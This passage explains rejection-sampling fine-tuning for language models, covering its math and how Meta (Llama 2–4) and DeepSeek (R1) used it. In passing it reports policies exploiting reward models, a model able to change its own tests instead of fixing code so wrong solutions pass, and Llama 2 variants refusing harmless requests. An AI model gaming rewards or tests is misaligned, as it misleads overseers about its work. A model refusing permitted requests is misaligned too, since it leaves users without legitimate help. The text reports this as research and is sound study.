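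Tong and colleagues sampled more instead, using two rules. The first collects 40 correct solutions to every problem. The second collects a number proportional to the problem's failure rate, with at least one for the easiest problems and up to 192 for the hardest. Because a few problems might never reach their quota, each has a limit on total draws. Under the first rule, a limit of 2,048 let more than 90% of problems reach their quota, using about 5 million draws in total. The second rule needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to fill the quotas for as many problems. Tong and colleagues went further, drawing about 150 million solutions in all, which took about 160 GPU-days with a 7-billion-parameter model. With the same number of training examples, both rules beat plain rejection sampling on average across six benchmarks, though by only about a point for base models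 already strong at mathematics.

The prompts that need the most samples to produce a correct answer can also yield the least reliable training examples. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to any prompt reach the right result by faulty reasoning. If 90% of the answers to a prompt pass, about one kept answer in 90 has faulty reasoning, but if only 5% pass, one in five does.

Yuan and colleagues deduplicated solutions that used the same equations. Deduplication evens out the number of answers per prompt only indirectly, by removing near-copies, which are most common on easy prompts. Anil and colleagues describe keeping one answer from each group of duplicates as equivalent to adding a reward for rarity. Deduplication preserves variety among the answers to a prompt but can't supply a correct answer that sampling missed.

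### Fine-tuning on correct answers as a policy gradient

Counting examples shows what the training set contains, but not how it changes the model. For that one needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Let π(*y*|*x*) be the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*. The pass rate *p* is the sum of π(*y*|*x*) over all correct answers. Because ∇π = π·∇log π,

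∇*p* = Σ ∇π(*y*|*x*) = Σ π(*y*|*x*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*) = E[ *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*|*x*) ]

where the sums run over correct answers, *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the expectation is over answers sampled from the model. This is the gradient that STaR approximates, written for one prompt. Averaging *r*·∇log π over a batch of samples estimates it, and ∇log π for a correct answer is the direction SFT takes when it trains on that answer.

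If a round keeps every correct answer, its first update is therefore a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for incorrect ones, and no baseline. A baseline is a number that an RL algorithm subtracts from each reward, such as the group's average score in GRPO.

The match is exact only at the moment of sampling, before the round drifts off-policy. An exact correction would multiply each answer's contribution by ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Ordinary SFT leaves ρ out. Since ρ is never less than 1 + log ρ,

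new pass rate = E_old[ *r* · ρ ] ≥ E_old[ *r* · (1 + log ρ) ]

and the right-hand side is the SFT objective plus a constant. SFT thus raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The two sides are equal when ρ is 1 and separate as training proceeds: for an answer that has become ten times as likely, ρ is 10 and the bound uses 3.3. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits this analysis to Qin and Springenberg, whose remedy is to put the ratio back, within limits. Sampling again also restores the match, which is what a new round does.

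Leaving out wrong answers makes training on old samples safer. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective then has an upper bound, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. A log-probability has no lower bound, so repeatedly reducing the probability of the same wrong answers can ruin a model.

The 18-to-1 ratio of easy to hard examples overstates the difference in their effect on the first update. Other things being equal, that update raises the log-odds of a correct answer in proportion to *np*(1 − *p*), which is 1.44 for the easy prompt and 0.76 for the hard one. Each easy example has little effect because the model already answers that prompt correctly most of the time. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at a pass rate of 50%, and Singh and colleagues saw the largest gains on problems the base model solved 25% to 75% of the time. Over several passes through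 a fixed training set, though, a model also learns the wording of its examples, and 95% of these examples answer the easy prompt.

### One correct answer per prompt

Keeping one randomly chosen correct answer per prompt changes the objective. Dividing ∇*p* by *p* gives

∇log *p* = ∇*p* / *p* = E[ ∇log π(*y*|*x*) | *y* is correct ]

so a single random correct answer is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the log pass rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5% to 10% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%, which favors hard prompts.

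The estimate is unbiased only for prompts with at least one correct answer. Including prompts with none multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as *ANCORA* (2026) notes. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) shows that, with *n* samples, the method follows the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@*n*/*n*, where pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. Drawing more answers brings this objective closer to the log pass rate. By contrast, when a round keeps every correct answer, more draws only make the estimate less noisy.

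The next table gives the weight each method puts on improving a prompt's pass rate. Only comparisons within a row matter, and the GRPO row assumes large groups.

| Method | Objective | Weight at *p* = 0.9 | Weight at *p* = 0.5 | Weight at *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every correct answer | *p* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep one correct answer out of 16 | close to log *p* | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| Sample until a fixed number are correct | log *p* | 1.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
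| GRPO | arcsin √*p* | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive all of these objectives from one general formula and see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain pass rate. A flexible enough model maximizes every one of them by answering every prompt correctly, so the choice matters only until the model can do that. They expect the best objective to vary by task.

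Tajwar and colleagues have evidence for the logarithm. They trained two small Qwen3 models on mathematics with an RL method that divides by the number of correct answers, as in the formula above. In seven of eight tests, it improved pass@*k* over both the starting model and a GRPO-trained one. But the method samples new answers at every step, and its practical version also lowers the probability of wrong ones, so the result is stronger evidence for the weighting than for rejection-sampling rounds.

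The log pass rate also connects the method to expectation-maximization, the "EM" in ReST-EM. The idea is to treat "the answer is correct" as an observed fact and the text of the answer as unknown. For any distribution *q* over correct answers,

log *p* ≥ −KL(*q* ‖ π)

The expectation step holds the model fixed and chooses the *q* that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. This *q* is the model's own distribution restricted to correct answers, and it makes the two sides equal. Sampling and filtering draws from this *q*. The maximization step holds *q* fixed and changes the model to bring π closer to *q*, which is SFT on the filtered answers. Neither step can lower the bound, so the log pass rate, averaged over the training prompts, can't fall from one round to the next.

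The guarantee requires unlimited samples and perfect optimization, and it doesn't cover new problems, so ReST-EM's overfitting on APPS doesn't contradict it. The exact procedure also gives every prompt equal total weight, whereas ReST-EM weights each problem by its number of kept solutions, capped at ten. This puts ReST-EM between the first two rows of the table.

### What GRPO adds

GRPO uses two things that a round discards or lacks: wrong answers and fresh samples.

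Subtracting a baseline from every reward lets training lower the probability of wrong answers, but it doesn't change the expected gradient if the samples come from the current model, because ∇log π averages to zero over all the model's possible answers. It does reduce noise. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct, for example, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so they don't change the model. A rejection-sampling round that keeps all 16 trains on examples that can't improve accuracy on that prompt but do pull the model toward the wordings it happened to sample.

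Fresh samples matter more the longer training lasts, because the changing policy makes new mistakes and finds new solutions that a fixed training set doesn't contain. *DeepSeekMath* separates the effect of fresh samples from that of learning from wrong answers by testing an "online" version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples from the current policy but still ignores wrong answers. GRPO outperformed it, so fresh samples alone did not account for GRPO's advantage over the offline version.

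### Temperature

Sampling temperature affects all of these calculations because it changes the distribution of answers. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores two points higher, its probability is 95% at a temperature of 0.7, 88% at 1 and 79% at 1.5.

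Lower temperatures usually produce better answers on average but less variety, so the best temperature depends on *n*. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at a low temperature, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 at a high one. A single answer is better on average at the low temperature, while the best of four is about equally good at either. The best of 30 averages 2.04 at the low temperature and 2.56 at the high one. The best temperature also changes as the model is trained, so Meta readjusted it during Llama 2's training.

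With a temperature other than 1, the samples do not come from the policy that SFT trains, and the link to the policy gradient becomes approximate even for the first update. Singh and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Fine-tuning on such samples would make a model's usual answers more probable even if no scorer had filtered them. This sharpening may therefore account for part of a higher test score after a round. The control model trained on randomly chosen answers is sharpened in the same way, so its gain can be used to estimate that part.

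## Running rounds with a reward model: Llama 2 and Llama 3

The formulas in the previous section assume a fixed scorer. Meta retrained its reward models as the policy changed over the rounds for Llama 2 and Llama 3. It also changed which model generated the answers, what instructions that model was given, and which answers were kept. Meta's two papers describe these choices in unusual detail but rarely report the effect of any one choice on its own.

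### The five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Llama 2-Chat is the conversational version of Llama 2. Meta first trained it by SFT, mainly on 27,540 examples from paid annotators. Researchers compared 180 of the human-written answers with the trained model's and found that the model's were often about as good. Meta then shifted its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

In *Llama 2*, Meta gives another reason for the shift. A model that imitates human writers also learns from their worst work, and it can't write better than the best of them. But annotators can judge which of two answers is better even if they couldn't have written either.

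For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model at different temperatures, chose the better one and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained two reward models on them, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. On held-out comparisons, the helpfulness model scored the annotator's choice higher 63.2% of the time. This figure was 80.7% when the annotator found one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible. The scores could therefore usually rule out a clearly bad answer, but using them to choose among several good ones was probably not much better than choosing at random.

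The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. As they accumulated, Meta trained better reward models and then new versions of the chat model, which it called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, after "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Before each new version, annotators compared answers from the latest one, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Gulcehre and colleagues suggested the same remedy for ReST a month after Meta's paper. Meta also checked its scores against those of a more general reward model, trained on public preference data, and saw no sign that the two sets of scores were diverging. Lambert, reviewing *Llama 2* in the week of its release, estimated that the preference data cost about $25 million at market rates.

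In each round, Meta sampled *K* answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best available reward model, and ran SFT on the top answer for each prompt. The paper doesn't give a value for *K*. Meta trained each new version from the base model, whereas RAFT and ReST continue from the current model. Improvements could therefore pass from one version to the next only through the training answers.

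Only the largest model, the 70B, generated answers. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B model's selected answers, which distilled the larger model into them and avoided sampling separately from each one. The smaller models' results therefore don't show how well a small model can improve by selecting from its own answers. Meta left analysis of the distillation's effect for future work.

Meta estimated what a round could gain by plotting the highest and median reward among *N* answers, for *N* from 1 to 100, averaged over its training prompts. The median stays flat while the highest reward keeps rising, as the best-of-*n* formulas predict. Meta interprets the gap between the two curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. Because this gain is measured in reward, some of it comes from answers that the reward model scores too highly.

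Temperature affects how large this gap is, and the best setting changed as training went on. For a version that had already been through RLHF, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest rewards when Meta sampled 10 to 100 answers. Lambert gives a lower range, 0.7 to 1.0, as common. A likely reason for the difference is that training on selected answers makes a model's output less varied, so getting the same variety requires a higher temperature.

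The loss of variety was greater on factual prompts than on creative ones. Meta gave successive versions of the model ten prompts of each kind and sampled 25 answers to each prompt at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. In later versions, raising the temperature still produced more varied answers to creative prompts, such as a request for a poem. But for factual prompts, such as a question about a capital city, later versions increasingly gave the same answer at any temperature. This consistency is desirable in a finished assistant, but it leaves the next round with fewer distinct answers to choose from.

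### How V3 lost its rhymes

Through V3, Meta trained each version only on answers sampled from the version before it. The model kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Its researchers found this by reading the model's output rather than from a benchmark.

Meta treats the loss of rhyming ability as forgetting and doesn't investigate the cause, but the design of the rounds suggests one. V3 started from the base model, so it could learn to rhyme in a chat only from pretraining, V2's selected answers, and the original SFT examples if Meta still included them. If few of the selected answers rhymed well, or if rhyme had little effect on the reward model's scores, V3 would have had few good examples to imitate. The average reward could still rise because few prompts ask for poems.

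From then on, Meta also trained on the top-scoring answers from all earlier, weaker versions, including V1 and V2, a practice known as replay. Meta reports, without giving figures, that the change improved performance considerably and fixed the problem. V4 also benefited from newer preference data, so replay may not explain all of the improvement.

### What PPO added to Llama 2

For Llama 2, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until V4. After that, it also ran PPO on the model produced by each rejection-sampling round. Lambert's later summary, the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, lists rejection sampling followed by PPO for every Llama 2 round, which doesn't match Meta's account of the early versions.

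Meta says rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it samples *K* answers to each prompt, while Meta's PPO sampled one. PPO has more depth because each batch of answers comes from a policy already updated on the previous batch, whereas a rejection-sampling round draws all its answers from the policy it started with. Meta adds that repeated rounds make the methods more alike.

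The PPO settings show how much the two methods differed in depth. Each iteration drew 512 answers and updated the policy eight times, and a run lasted 200 to 400 iterations. PPO therefore updated the policy 1,600 to 3,200 times in a run and sampled from the latest policy at each iteration, whereas rejection sampling got a new policy to sample from only once per version. A full PPO run drew about 100,000 to 200,000 answers, as many as rejection sampling would draw with ten answers each to 10,000 to 20,000 prompts.

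A PPO iteration on the 70B model took about 330 seconds, so a run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. PPO alternates between generating answers and training on them, and Meta's method of splitting the model across processors for training at first made generation about 20 times slower. Meta fixed this by reassembling the weights before each batch of answers. A rejection-sampling round can generate all its answers before training starts, using software built for generation.

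PPO also needed a single reward on a suitable scale. Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then rescaled the result to balance it against the KL penalty. Choosing the best of *K* answers doesn't require this rescaling. Meta doesn't say how it combined the two scores when ranking answers for rejection sampling.

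The evidence for PPO's effect is a chart of each version's win rate against ChatGPT on helpfulness and safety. One panel uses Meta's reward models as the judge and the other uses GPT-4. Both show V5 before and after PPO. The chart doesn't print the values, but in his review, Lambert describes PPO's effect as "a small nudge" toward the top right, where both win rates are higher.

Most of the improvement had come earlier. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, before Meta had used PPO. Meta acknowledges that these results may favor Llama 2-Chat, since the rounds had used such models to select answers. Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters saw almost no difference. On about 4,000 prompts, none about coding or reasoning, they preferred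 the 70B model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties. Excluding ties, Llama 2-Chat won about 53%.

The small gap between the two V5 models could partly be chance. The helpfulness test had 584 prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. A small effect would also be weak evidence against PPO, because PPO started from a nearly finished model that several rounds had already improved. To learn which method makes better use of computing time, Meta would have had to spend the same 18 to 37 hours on another round of rejection sampling.

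### Six rounds for Llama 3

A year later, Meta dropped PPO and kept rejection sampling. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each post-trained in six rounds.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 5 versions | 6 |
| Answers per prompt | Not disclosed | Usually 10 to 30 |
| Model that writes the answers | Latest 70B version | Usually the best model from the previous round, or the best for a particular skill |
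| Scorer | Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety | One reward model, followed by other filters |
| Training after SFT | PPO, after V4 | DPO in every round |

Each round began with new human comparisons. Annotators could now also edit the answer they preferred, or prompt the model to improve it, which gave some prompts three ranked answers (edited, chosen and rejected). Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, leaving out pairs in which the answers were too similar. It then sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model on these answers, together with other model-generated data and a small amount of human-written data, and then trained it with DPO, mainly on the latest comparisons. Finally, Meta averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings,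 and used the best models to generate answers for the next round.

Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction-following. Meta gives no scores for this comparison, and comparing DPO with PPO doesn't show that rejection sampling is better than PPO. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta says that more complex RL algorithms tend to be less stable and harder to scale. In Llama 3's rounds, rejection sampling supplied good answers for the model to imitate, and DPO taught it to avoid answers that annotators had rejected.

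DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, so Meta added a small SFT term to push the preferred answer's probability back up. It also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO calculation. These tokens appear in both answers, so DPO pushed their probability up and down at once, and Meta suspected that this caused models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

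Drawing up to 30 answers per prompt from a large model is slow. Meta sped it up with PagedAttention, which manages the memory a model uses while generating text. It lets the system store the processed prompt once and share it among all the answers. Meta also started an answer only when there was enough memory to finish it at the maximum length. Together, these measures more than doubled the speed of generation.

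Meta sometimes generated answers with a different model from the one it was training. For programming prompts, it used a "code expert". To make the expert, Meta copied the main model partway through pretraining and trained the copy on a trillion more tokens, over 85% of them code. It then post-trained the expert separately. The expert's answers were off-policy for the main model, so any gain on code came partly from distilling the expert, not only from selection.

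For Llama 3's answers in languages other than English, Meta at first chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1. Higher temperatures made answers more creative but also made the model switch languages mid-text. In the final round Meta used 0.6, about half the 1.2 to 1.3 that produced the highest rewards for Llama 2. A temperature that maximizes the best score among many answers can still produce faults that the reward model doesn't reliably penalize. Meta also checked that each answer was in the right language and script before the reward model ranked it.

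Meta published the share of rejection-sampled answers only for the multilingual part of Llama 3's SFT data, where they made up 18.8%. Material adapted from other NLP tasks made up 44.2%, translated reasoning problems 34.6% and human-written examples 2.4%.

### Hidden instructions during sampling

A reward model can only select from the answers that the language model generates. Meta widened the range of answers by giving the language model instructions during generation, then trained it to answer the same way without them.

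For Llama 2's safety training, Meta placed a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a risky request and sampled an answer. It then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the request alone, a technique called context distillation. The added sentence helped most when the model's original answer, given without it, was poor, but it could make a good answer vague and preoccupied with generic concerns. Meta therefore kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. This is best-of-two selection with answers from two different prompts.

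After V3, Meta used a related method, Ghost Attention, to keep the model following an instruction, such as a request to play a public figure, throughout a conversation. Meta attached the instruction to every user message while the latest model generated its answers, then kept it in only the first message of the training example. The resulting model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns.

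In later rounds of Llama 3, Meta used system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation, to steer the tone, style and format of the sampled answers. For code, the instructions were to write readable, thorough and well-documented programs. In Meta's example, the system prompt led the model to add comments, choose clearer variable names and write code that used less memory. The reward model then ranked answers that mostly had the intended style already.

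### Filters that remove hard prompts

The best of 30 answers can still be bad, so Meta filtered the Llama 3 data further after selecting answers with the reward model. Answers in the early rounds contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. Meta wrote rules to remove or modify the worst cases and to control how often phrases like "I'm sorry" appeared in the data.

Next, Meta counted a remaining example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model gave it full marks for qualities such as accuracy and tone. The two ratings often differed, and in an internal test Meta found more of the good examples by accepting those that passed on either rating. Some difference is expected, since reward scores are not necessarily comparable across prompts.

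Meta also measured difficulty by counting the separate intentions in a prompt, treating prompts with more intentions as more complex, and by having a Llama 3 model rate difficulty on a three-point scale. To remove near-duplicates, Meta grouped similar conversations and sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, from highest to lowest. It then went down each list and kept a conversation only if it was different enough from those already kept.

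The filter for code shows why difficulty needed this attention. Many sampled answers mixed text with fragments of code that could not run on their own, so Meta couldn't test them automatically. Instead, earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only answers with both. Benchmark scores fell because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of the hardest prompts, where the model most often made mistakes. Meta kept the standard but had the answers to some of the hardest prompts revised until they passed, which gave the best results.

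In Meta's experiments with images, most of the available data had a correct answer to each question but no explanation. Meta therefore sampled several answers with explanations, kept those that matched the known answer and trained on them. Some reached the right answer with a wrong explanation, more often on questions that the model rarely answered correctly. Meta deliberately removed these hard questions by discarding all the answers to any question whose pass rate was below a threshold. It then used the reward model to select the best remaining answers, and found it useful to keep more than one per question. The answers not selected could still serve as rejected examples for DPO.

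Meta could revise a program that failed, but a wrong explanation that ends in the right answer passes the check, so it isn't flagged for revision. For mathematics, Meta filtered solutions by their final answers. To catch errors in the reasoning, it also asked Llama 3 to check the solutions, ran any code in the solutions, and used reward models that score individual steps.

In an ordinary round, a model learns nothing from factual questions it always gets wrong, but Meta used such questions to teach Llama 3 when to decline to answer. Meta wrote questions about passages from the pretraining data, sampled several answers to each and had Llama 3 compare them with the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta trained the model on it.

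### Why the 405B model could not learn from its own code

Llama 3's smaller models improved significantly at programming when trained on data generated by a larger, more capable model. The 405B model had no larger model to learn from, and in Meta's first experiments, training it on programming data it had generated itself didn't help and sometimes made it worse.

This fits the theory in the previous section that, without a filter, the expected first update from a model's own answers is zero. That leaves only noise and any mistakes in the sampled answers. The smaller models could gain without a filter because the larger model's answers were better than theirs. Meta doesn't say exactly how it selected the 405B model's data here, so the experiments may not have been a pure test of unfiltered training.

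Meta's solution was to run the code. It created about a million programming conversations in this way:

1. The model wrote a programming problem inspired by a random snippet of real code.
2. It wrote a solution, with comments explaining its reasoning.
3. Software checked the solution for errors such as bad syntax and uninitialized variables.
4. The model wrote unit tests, and the system ran the solution against them.
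5. If any check failed, the model saw the error messages and tried again.
6. Meta kept only conversations whose final code passed every check.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Plain rejection sampling would have discarded those attempts and relied on finding a correct one among the other samples. The error message gives the model new information, so it can solve problems where fresh attempts would mostly repeat the same mistake.

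The model wrote the tests used to check its code, and after a failure it could change the tests instead of the code, so a wrong solution could pass if the tests contained the same misunderstanding. Meta acknowledges that the process only approximates correctness. Meta repeated it over several rounds and reports that each improved model produced better data for the next. It doesn't give the 405B model's scores with and without the million conversations.

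Running code is of little help in judging explanations or documentation. For these tasks, Meta had Llama 3 describe an existing program and then rebuild the program from the description alone. Llama 3 compared the result with the original, and Meta kept the examples with the highest ratings. This approach yielded about 1.2 million conversations across these and other programming tasks, such as debugging. The original program serves as a reference answer, which allows something close to verification on tasks that normally have no verifier.

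### The missing comparison

Neither paper includes an ablation comparing the same model trained with and without rejection sampling. In both papers, each new round also brought new human comparisons, a better reward model and usually more prompts. Llama 3's rounds also included DPO, weight averaging and millions of model-written examples. The steady progress from one version to the next therefore shows that the whole process worked, but not how much selecting the best of *K* answers contributed.

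Tool use is the only case for which Meta reports the effect of leaving out rejection sampling. When it taught Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and a mathematics service, it skipped the method because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. Instead, annotators compared pairs of individual messages within a conversation and edited one when both were poor. Meta doesn't explain the lack of gains or give the scores. The annotators' edits may already have given the model better examples than it could have sampled.

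*Llama 2* contains a controlled test of the training mix. Meta trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding different amounts of safety data, from none to all of about 100,000 examples. As safety data increased, safety scores rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. However, the models also refused more harmless requests, which the average helpfulness score did not reveal. They did so especially on 210 prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The test shows that the composition of the data matters, but it doesn't compare selected answers with unselected ones.

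### Llama 4 and the return to online RL

In April 2025, less than nine months after the Llama 3 paper, Meta announced a different order of training. According to *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025), it post-trained Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, with light SFT, then online RL, then light DPO. The announcement doesn't name the RL algorithm or mention rejection sampling, which may still have produced some of the SFT data. Meta's *Llama 4* web page now lists later models called Muse.

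Meta says it made the change because SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model". A model trained heavily on fixed answers explores less during RL, which Meta says lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Llama 2 needed higher sampling temperatures after several rounds, which suggests a similar loss of variety in its answers. This loss matters less when SFT is the main method of improvement, because developers can raise the temperature each round and keep only the best answer, whereas RL after SFT is limited to the variety that remains.

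Meta also used Llama models to rate the difficulty of the SFT data and removed more than half of it as too easy. For Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training at the time, Meta removed 95%. These cuts went further than Llama 3's filters, which had favored difficult examples but still left SFT a large role in post-training.

Meta continued to favor harder prompts during RL. It alternated between training Maverick and using the updated model to filter the prompts, keeping those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it used pass@*k* to find hard prompts, arranged them in order of increasing difficulty and dropped any on which all the answers got the same score. A rejection-sampling round can also choose its prompts by pass rate, but those measurements go out of date as the model improves, whereas Meta's RL runs updated them throughout training.

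Meta credits the new approach with a "step change in performance" but publishes no comparison with the Llama 3 recipe. It had earlier objected to RL's cost and instability, and the announcement addresses the cost. Meta rebuilt its training system so that different models could run on separate processors instead of all having to share the same memory, and reports that this made training about ten times as efficient as in previous generations.

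## Placing a round between two stages of RL: DeepSeek-R1

Meta's account of Llama 4 leaves open whether a rejection-sampling round is still useful when post-training relies mainly on RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek had found a use for one three months earlier in R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 in two stages of RL with a rejection-sampling round between them. The model from the first RL stage generated the round's examples, and the second stage started from a model trained on them.

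*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first appeared as a short paper published with the model. A second, much longer version gives scores for three intermediate checkpoints, which DeepSeek calls Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Readers can use these scores to compare the model just before the round with the model just after it, which isn't possible with Meta's papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

### R1-Zero and the four stages of R1

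All the models in the pipeline derive from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek had already built a chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model.

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from V3-Base by RL alone. It skipped SFT because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and a model that imitates them may never discover those habits, according to the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The RL algorithm was GRPO. The model was rewarded for correct results, which software checked by matching the final answer or running tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it found that the policy may learn to exploit them during a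 long RL run.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek says the base model, V3-Base, had seen many worked solutions in pretraining, so it could already write plausible attempts for RL to select from.

R1-Zero reasoned well but was a poor assistant. It mixed languages within an answer, and its final summary gave little more than the result. DeepSeek therefore used it as a source of data for a second model, R1, which it trained in four stages:

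1. SFT of V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's answers, after filtering and rewriting. DeepSeek calls this the cold start, and it produced Dev1.
2. RL on reasoning problems, which produced Dev2.
3. A rejection-sampling round with Dev2's answers, mixed with other data, which produced Dev3.
4. RL on both reasoning and general prompts, which produced R1.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes this sequence as a loop in which each stage gathers material for the next. This began before the second stage, with the cold start, which is itself a small rejection-sampling round. DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0 and kept the correct, readable ones, using rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question where necessary, and wrote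 a summary. Lambert puts the cold-start set at more than 100,000 examples, but DeepSeek says "thousands".

Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model imitated their versions to rewrite more examples, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek says it chose this style mainly to make the product more appealing, and warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

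For code, building the verifier took more work than sampling. DeepSeek collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming-contest sites that don't publish their original tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded any test that known correct submissions failed, and from the rest selected tests that caught known wrong submissions. Checking the tests against known submissions addresses the weakness in Llama 3's programming data, where the same model wrote both the solution and its tests.

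The second stage repeated R1-Zero's RL from the new starting point, with an added reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek used it anyway to improve readability.

### How DeepSeek built the 800,000 examples

After the first RL stage converged, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from the resulting checkpoint and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek doesn't report how many answers it sampled, at what temperature, or what share of them passed. It also doesn't describe any cap on answers per prompt or extra sampling for hard prompts, so the training set may have overrepresented problems the model already solved easily.

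The RL stage had used only problems whose answers rules could check. For this round, DeepSeek added problems whose answers rules can't reliably compare, and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the model's answers. V3 received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, wrote an analysis, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. DeepSeek instructed it to look for major errors in the reasoning as well as in the conclusion, which an answer matcher can't do. V3 is much weaker at math than the model it was judging, but comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem. DeepSeek found this kind of judging robust when the right answer is a phrase or a sentence, but less robust for long or open-ended writing.

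DeepSeek removed even correct answers if their reasoning mixed languages, ran to long paragraphs or contained code blocks. These filters served the same purpose as Llama 3's rules against emojis and apologies. They also let DeepSeek train out habits that the RL reward had not eliminated, because a policy that mixes languages in some of its answers can still produce a training set free of mixing once those answers are removed.

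The round yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others, including writing, factual questions, translation, and software-engineering work such as repairing programs and building web pages. Many of these came from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. For some of the prompts, V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators checked the output. Simple messages such as "hello" got no chain of thought.

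| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49% | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26% | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22% | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% | 100% |

The total is about 4.3 billion tokens. General prompts account for more than a fifth of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because their answers are short. If every token counts equally in training, as it often does in SFT, the general data had much less influence than its share of examples suggests. The four reasoning domains total about 627,000 examples, somewhat more than the 600,000 in DeepSeek's description, and the general row falls short of 200,000 by a similar amount. The software-engineering examples probably explain the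 difference, since DeepSeek describes them with the non-reasoning data but seems to count them as code.

Nearly all the examples are single exchanges, and DeepSeek acknowledges that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The second version of the paper announces a public release of the SFT and RL data but gives "xxx" in place of the address. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check how difficult the selected problems were or how often each one recurs.

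### Which model DeepSeek fine-tuned

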